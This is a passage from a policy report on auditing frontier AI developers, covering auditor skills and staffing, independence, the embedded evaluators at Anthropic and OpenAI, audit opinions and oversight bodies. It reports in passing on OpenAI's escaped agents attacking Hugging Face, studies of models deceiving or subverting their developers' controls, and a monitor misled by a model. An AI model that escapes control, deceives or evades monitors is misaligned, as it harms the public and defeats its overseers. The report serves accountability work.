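Going from one year of experience to five multiplies the number of violations reported by e^0.184, an increase of about a fifth. The benefit peaks at around nine years, although both figures are approximate because the published estimates are rounded. However, teams with a member who had audited the same factory before reported 4% fewer violations.

Teams of women reported about 6% more violations than teams of men, and mixed teams about 7% more. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers, who are mostly women, talk more openly to women, while some male managers find it easier to talk to men. Similarly, testers at an AI company might say more to an auditor who has worked as a tester.

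The study's main weakness is that nobody knew how many violations each factory really had, so highly trained auditors may have been stricter rather than more accurate. All the auditors had also met the company's minimum standard, so the results show the effect of extra training but not the effect of lacking a skill altogether. The study counted graduate degrees in any subject, so it can't show whether a doctorate in biology helps an auditor judge biological risk.

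The finding on training probably carries over best, since compliance auditors at AI companies will also work through lists of controls and look for altered records. The effect could be larger there, because an unfiltered bulk service is harder to notice than a locked fire exit, which anyone can discover by trying the door. Auditors can miss even visible hazards, though. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan a few weeks after auditors had certified it against a respected labour standard. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

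### Assurance firms or AI specialists

The six skills are split between two professions competing for the work. Assurance firms, which include accounting firms and companies that certify information security, know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Specialist AI evaluators such as METR know how models behave.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, makes the case for the assurance profession in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest. She argues that the profession has spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality control in finance, cybersecurity and privacy, and that an opinion is only as credible as the assessors and evidence behind it. She concedes that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, and that neither an assurance background nor a technical one automatically qualifies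 someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups of specialists too close to the leading companies, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Defenders reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do.

Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, criticised the specialists' methods. He told Curi that many evaluations look only at performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes software with security holes or how much its answers to prompts vary. Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients, so the specialists are its competitors.

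Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. The companies would certainly have the expertise, but Curi reports that some people think such fierce competitors are unlikely to do this.

AI researchers and assurance firms can each do work the other would struggle with. METR's questions about training led Anthropic to correct its evidence on whether Opus 4 could hide its intentions, and a firm without AI researchers would probably not have known to ask them. But most of the breaches at Larkfield were ordinary control failures, such as a late signature or an exception that a sales manager had no right to grant. Assurance firms check for such failures every day, although inspectors in finance still find poor audits after decades of standards.

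In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them in American high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and proposed dividing the work between private firms and public bodies. Private firms, under public supervision, would do most of the governance and security audits and simpler black-box tests. Public bodies would be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need deeper access to a model, because the information is sensitive and checking a developer's claims is expensive. The proposal is based on how other industries divide the work, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure which arrangement catches more problems.

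Someone trained in assurance is probably the better lead for a compliance audit, since the final judgement is whether the evidence meets a criterion. That holds only if the specialists can record their disagreement in the report. Otherwise, an accountant could overrule a biologist on biology without readers knowing. An AI specialist would be the more natural lead for an adequacy review, which judges the rules themselves.

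The two professions have started to combine. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and the AI Underwriting Company. It pairs SOC 2, a standard examination of a company's controls over data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Anthropic has brought in embedded evaluators from both professions, through the consulting firm Accenture and METR.

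### Finding enough qualified people

People with these skills are scarce and have well-paid alternatives. Stein and colleagues collected average salaries from job websites in 2024 and found $150,000 to $182,000 for a deep learning engineer, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant. They also want auditors with deep access to highly capable models to hold security clearances, because the flaws these auditors find could show other people how to misuse a model. That requirement would further reduce the number of eligible auditors.

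They also estimated how many people it would take to audit one model if the risks were high. The figures cover the period from about 2025 to 2027:

| Task | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check the records of quality management | 1 to 3 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Check the records of risk management | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Test the company's cybersecurity | 2 to 5 | 1 month |
| Have experts search the model for dangerous abilities | 10 to 100 | 1 month |
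| Judge all the evidence from model tests | 3 to 20 | 1 month |

These are rough guesses, but they imply that a compliance audit needs far fewer experts than a full testing programme, because the auditors mostly check tests that others have run. The scarce specialists can then focus on the few questions that require their expertise.

Stein and colleagues estimated how many staff a public body would need from the size of existing regulators. They divided the number of relevant staff at each agency by its industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American advanced AI industry in 2024. Aviation has about 29 such staff per billion dollars, which gives 600 to 900 people for AI after allowing for uncertainty. Medical devices have about 6.5, which gives 100 to 200. They concluded that a country like the United States might need hundreds of audit staff, including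 computer engineers, compliance specialists and experts in fields such as cybersecurity. At the Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself, more than 70% of audit team members are technical specialists.

The method can overestimate the staff needed, because revenue can grow much faster than the number of models to audit. At aviation's rate, every extra $10 billion in revenue would add about 290 people to the estimate, even if the same companies released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues call their figures a first approximation and acknowledge that demand for audits may not grow with the industry's size. They suggest that a public body keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on when demand rises.

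Developers could ease the shortage of expertise by keeping better records, because experts who have to reconstruct what happened from message threads have less time to judge it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes AI auditing as a field without settled tools, measures or expertise. It says many developers treat documentation as optional and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

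Buyers of audits also need a way to tell which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties. An auditor could then hold an endorsement in biological risk but not in security, and a company that hired an auditor without the relevant endorsement could not claim that it had no way of knowing. The altered release files suggested earlier for measuring detection rates would also make a good exam, since the examiners would know which breaches a candidate should find.

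California has begun to build something similar. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it sets up a voluntary scheme in which a state agency certifies "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, with requirements meant to ensure that these organizations have the right expertise. A second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive describes the law's standards as covering independence, transparency and integrity, but does not mention competence.

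A certificate under SB 813 may not mean its holder is good at compliance work. A legislative analysis from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, written before the bill passed, defined certificate holders by their expertise in judging whether AI systems "substantially exceed minimum compliance requirements". That work is closer to an adequacy review, and an organisation could excel at it without having anyone who knows how to trace an approval.

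California has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations, a year after the companies in the White House accord are due to have hired their auditors, so those companies will have to judge auditors' competence themselves. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

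### AI agents as audit staff

AI agents already do some of the work. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models to investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the credits free. The same amount would pay a deep learning engineer for more than two years at the higher of the 2024 salaries, and it is in the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire audit at the lowest assurance level. Agents are therefore not always cheaper than people, but they can read far more. An agent could read every message about a release and list those in which a tester objected.

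METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Related models may share blind spots, so the investigating model could find the attacker's reasoning more convincing than it should. Nothing public suggests this happened, but one of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. Having another company's model read the same material would reduce the risk. If a developer refuses to send its internal messages to a rival, the auditor could run a model with public weights on the developer's own computers.

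Automated auditors erred often enough in the experiments with planted faults that a human has to check every breach they report and a random sample of the records they clear. If the human rereads 300 cleared records and finds no missed breach, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the cleared records contain a breach that a human reader would recognise. If 50,000 records were cleared, several hundred could still contain such a breach.

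The person who rereads those records needs the same skills as an auditor working without an agent. A generalist who overlooks the refusals in Larkfield's test results will also overlook them when checking an agent's summary. Agents also do little to replace interviews, because a tester afraid of losing their job is unlikely to confide in software running on the company's computers. The lead auditor is responsible for an agent's work, as for a subcontractor's, and should record which model read which files and with what instructions, so that another auditor can repeat the search.

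## Independence, publication and what follows a finding

Audits make deployments safer only if auditors are free to look for breaches and report them, and if others are likely to act on the findings. Even an auditor with the skill and access to find a breach may leave it out to keep the client, the client may cut it from the published report, or the report's readers may not act on it. The best evidence of how much these conditions matter comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

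### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution in three seasons and reports to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement.

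The old system had strict formal safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, each team could cover at most 15 factories a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories shopped around for auditors. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably inventing them.

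The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers picked half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
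4. From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% actually did, so they caught at most about 12% of the violators.

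Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories in the new one. Their errors under the old system therefore came mainly from incentives, and more training would not have fixed them. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), mostly at the dirtiest factories.

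That fall also depended on the regulator. Before the trial, it considered the audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, but it often punished factories when it had good evidence of a violation. Duflo and colleagues think the factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that the regulator had approved the changes and helped run the study, so the factories had reason to think it would take the reports seriously.

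The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them produced the effect. Data from the second year suggest that paying for accuracy helped on its own, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. A smokestack's emissions are easy to measure again two weeks later, whereas an AI company makes a release decision once, and a second auditor would have to rely on whatever records survive. But the conflict of interest is the same wherever the audited company picks and pays the auditor, because a company that dislikes this year's report can hire somebody else next year.

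### METR inside Anthropic

Nobody assigns auditors to AI companies, so Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the outsiders they gave access to in the autumn of 2026 and negotiated the terms with them.

METR's six-person team at Anthropic works in the company's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. This arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets better than sending files to METR would. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

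Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its first large assessment at Anthropic, although the company let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, staffing and the use of AI.

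Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It could, however, redact any non-public information from the report METR published on 5 November. METR shared its main conclusions freely but said Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

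METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but have to trust METR's account of the missing material.

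The missing evidence bears on compliance because one threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. METR publicly estimates that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny, other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. A reader with only these figures could argue that Anthropic was well short of doubling or well past it. The redacted evidence might narrow the range, though METR cautions that much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

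Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, since helping competitors speed up could be dangerous. The redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, and an outsider cannot tell which motive decided a particular cut. They also prevent anyone else from repeating the analysis. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

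### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's programme is wider but shallower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Each has a set of questions and gets the access OpenAI considers necessary to answer them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also study selected tests, many transcripts and written arguments that the models are safe. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers the costs of computing, devices and workspace.

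OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

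Transluce decides what goes into its public report, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models used only inside the company. The second restriction keeps the deployments that outsiders see least out of the public report. If the audit found that only the internal model deceived its users, Transluce could not publish that finding. The board committee will still receive the complete findings.

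Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods their developers use to align and control them. They will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. Apollo Research made sure it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

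Under one of those conditions, Apollo Research's team cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, according to an Apollo Research statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say that it declined. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

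The rule on conversations protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, and a signed confirmation is stronger evidence than an interview note. But the rule works worst when an interview is the only evidence of a problem. Suppose the tester at Larkfield had told an assessor bound by this rule that a manager had asked by phone for the 53% score to be removed, and no document recorded the call. The assessor could publish this only if Larkfield confirmed it. Otherwise, readers would learn only that the company had refused to confirm something.

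METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements.

Little of the work at either company is compliance auditing:

| Assessor and company | Main question | Kind of work |
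|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | How does the company make decisions, and does it keep its safety commitments? | Partly compliance |
| METR at Anthropic, review of the August risk report | Was the risk low, and had models crossed the company's early warning threshold? | Risk assessment with a compliance question |
| METR at Anthropic, November report | How much does AI speed up the company's research? | Research and risk assessment |
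| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models try to subvert their developers' controls? | Risk assessment |
| METR at OpenAI | Did the largest training run produce misaligned behaviour? | Risk assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Do internal tests detect bad behaviour? | Assessment of the tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training? | Research for OpenAI |

The second row comes close because the auditor's criterion is the threshold in Anthropic's own policy. None of the four projects at OpenAI was designed to check whether the company followed its Preparedness Framework or assigned the missing risk tiers, though an assessor might come across the answer.

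### Objections to both arrangements

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that embedded evaluators would report incidents and verify that the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job because it lacked independence, staff and authority.

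Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants. METR's finances partly ease this concern, because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and so does not need Anthropic's money. But it does need Anthropic to grant it access, and an evaluator whose reputation rests on unusual access has a reason to avoid losing it.

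METR's record suggests that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. It found the evidence in one risk report inadequate and later concluded that models might already have crossed a threshold. But in both cases it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, so its independence has not yet been tested in the harder case where it thinks the risk is high and Anthropic does not.

Accenture and Anthropic set up a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is far too big to depend on the group's income, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose commitments it is checking.

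Whether an auditor has too few staff depends on the task. Stein and colleagues estimated that checking a company's risk management records would take one or two people up to a month, which is well within METR's capacity. But six people could not monitor everything that happens in a company of Anthropic's size, the way a team of supervisors might try to at a bank.

Gyges is right that the assessors lack authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, but Anthropic could take back any power METR has over it. The same is true at OpenAI. No law requires either company to admit these assessors, and nobody can penalise a breach of the White House accord. Transluce's published terms do not guarantee that the pilot will last the full six weeks. An assessor who had to leave early could make that public, and the embarrassment might deter a company, but it is the only sanction available. METR has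 said in the past that it did not mean to claim it was auditing anyone or providing meaningful oversight.

The main complaint about OpenAI is that it gives outside evaluators less access than it promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give them the same employee-level access that Anthropic was offering. Researchers consider the programme far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees on the facts and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

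Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds OpenAI's claim plausible but thinks leaving out the pledge looks like a retreat from it. He also questions Goodfire's role, which seems to him much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

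In OpenAI's defence, it calls this a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. Mowshowitz himself praises the choice of assessors and the questions they will investigate, and points out that OpenAI started voluntarily. Limited access on published terms is also more informative than broad access on secret terms, because readers can see which questions the assessors lacked the access to answer.

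### Three dismissals

Assessors inside a company rely on its staff to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed how risky that can be for the staff. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dismissed three members of its safety team for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

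OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. In a statement on 9 October, it added that an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits*.

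Both accounts could be true, because a job may involve working with outsiders while company rules limit what an employee can show them. Neither account comes from an independent investigation, so there is no good basis for deciding whether these three people broke a clear rule, misread a vague one or did what their managers had asked.

Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to be careful. A tester who knows about a dropped score has to judge whether mentioning it to an assessor would be treated as cooperation or as grounds for dismissal. California's SB 53 offers limited help, because it protects covered staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but doesn't list nonprofit evaluators among the recipients.

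OpenAI's new programme has a protocol for conversations between staff and assessors, which could reduce the uncertainty if it specifies what employees may share. A stronger version would guarantee that nobody can lose their job for answering an auditor truthfully. The company could still protect its secrets by restricting what the auditor may publish, as both companies already do.

### From an opinion to a decision

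Even an auditor who hears everything and publishes freely only produces an opinion. Financial auditing has four standard kinds, which would transfer easily to compliance with a safety framework. The last column shows how each might stop a release:

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | What could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The company kept its rules in every important respect | The company's own doubts, or an authority that learns of a danger the rules missed |
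| Qualified | The company kept its rules except for an important but contained breach, or the auditor could not check one contained area | Managers or the board, who may need to hold back only the affected part |
| Adverse | The breaches are important and widespread | The board, or an authority that uses the findings as evidence |
| None possible | The auditor lacked so much evidence that any conclusion would be unsafe | Only a rule that requires an opinion before launch |

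Larkfield broke four of its five promises, which would justify an adverse opinion. The auditor could not reach a conclusion on the fifth, to restrict a high-scoring model to vetted customers, because nobody had tested the version Larkfield sold. If Larkfield had also withheld its test logs and training records, the auditor might have been unable to give any opinion. Larkfield could have expected a qualified opinion, or even a clean one with a comment, if the board committee's late signature had been its only breach.

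A company with something to hide might prefer an auditor to reach no conclusion rather than an adverse one, since that sounds like a technical difficulty. The American securities regulator does not accept a listed company's annual accounts in either case, so the company has to resolve the problem or risk being delisted. Frontier AI has no such rule. A developer could adopt one by promising in its safety framework to launch only after an auditor had given a clean opinion, or a qualified one whose exceptions the board had accepted in writing.

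The auditor currently cannot halt a release, and most of the people with that power work for the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so it could use them as grounds for a delay. But the pilot's six-week timetable is not tied to any particular launch.

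Authorities have less direct powers. California's Attorney General can seek a fine under SB 53 when a developer breaks its own framework, but cannot use that law to order a model off the market. To get such an order, the state would have to persuade a court under its general laws, as it is trying to do in its lawsuit over OpenAI's escaped agents. The European Commission has the strongest power, because the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

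METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what a critical finding can achieve without any of these powers. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, and used the answers to argue that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and accepted it only because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests of the model.

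Anthropic prepared changes to the report in response, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated those changes. Publishing both is a good way to handle a finding because readers can see what the reviewer thought before the company responded. However, the reviews came out on 8 May, and the model had been on sale since February. If METR had concluded that the risk was high, Anthropic would have had to withdraw a model its customers already relied on, which is a much harder decision than delaying a launch.

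### A duty to answer

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, already requires large online platforms to respond to their auditors. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they met their duties under the act, such as assessing the risks their services pose to society, and kept any commitments they made under its codes of conduct.

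The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain any part that was impossible to audit. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor also recommends specific changes and a deadline for making them.

The platform then has one month to adopt a written response. For each recommendation, it must describe what it will do, or justify refusing and set out any alternative measures. It sends the audit and its response to the authorities and later publishes both, removing confidential details if necessary. The Commission can fine platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaking the act.

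This procedure allows for auditors' mistakes by letting a platform explain why it disagrees with a finding, but the platform cannot ignore or hide the finding. If Larkfield had faced the same rule and received its audit on 31 October, it would have had to explain by the end of November what it was doing about the unfiltered bulk service. Anyone who later found the service still unfiltered could have compared that with Larkfield's explanation.

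OpenAI has suggested a different kind of delay, in which the company would have time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. This is one of the principles for assessors that it published in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers follow a similar custom, and it makes sense for something like the bulk service, which criminals could exploit as soon as they read about it. It makes less sense for a missing approval or an omitted test, because publishing those puts nobody at risk. A good rule would limit the delay to findings that outsiders could misuse and set a maximum length.

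The European system still has the same weakness as Gujarat's, because platforms choose and pay their auditors. The act bars auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, selling the platform other services in the year before or after the audit, and auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules resemble the formal safeguards that failed in Gujarat, but the Commission receives the audit reports and has already opened its own investigations.

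### Oversight of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in American finance. The body could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. As a private organisation, it should be able to keep pace with the industry better than a government agency could.

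They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait for a set period before moving to or from the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The Gujarat trial suggests that changes to how auditors are paid should not be put off. The accounting board inspects audits and punishes bad ones, but listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. A similar board for AI would therefore bring in two of Gujarat's four changes, repeat checks and consequences for inaccuracy, without random assignment or central payment. The trial tested all four together, so it doesn't show whether those two would have worked on their own.

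A levy on large developers could easily cover central payment for audits. Auditing six companies at $1 million each, the lower end of the estimate for an AAL-2 audit, would cost $6 million a year. Random assignment is harder because qualified auditors are scarce and companies want to vet anyone who sees their secrets. The body could draw from a pool of accredited auditors and let a company reject one for a security risk or conflict of interest, much as OpenAI can with Transluce's staff. The company would have to give the body its reasons, so it could not reject auditors merely for being strict.

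Repeat checks would need to be more frequent than in Gujarat. If an auditor there faked ten readings, the chance that the agency would re-measure at least one was about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). An AI auditor might complete only two audits a year. If both were dishonest and the body re-checked audits at random at the same 20% rate, the chance of a re-check would be 36%. Because there are so few frontier developers, the body could instead repeat part of every audit, for example by choosing ten findings and asking for the evidence behind each.

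The same body could deal with redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts Anthropic's cuts to the METR report as a condition of getting it, but suggests that Congress should want to see the full version and endorses a proposal to subpoena the company. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to boards, executives and sometimes regulators. An oversight body with the right to read these reports could confirm that each cut protected a real secret and that the published conclusion still matched the evidence, without revealing what was cut. It would hold the secrets of every major developer, so it would need security at least as good as theirs.
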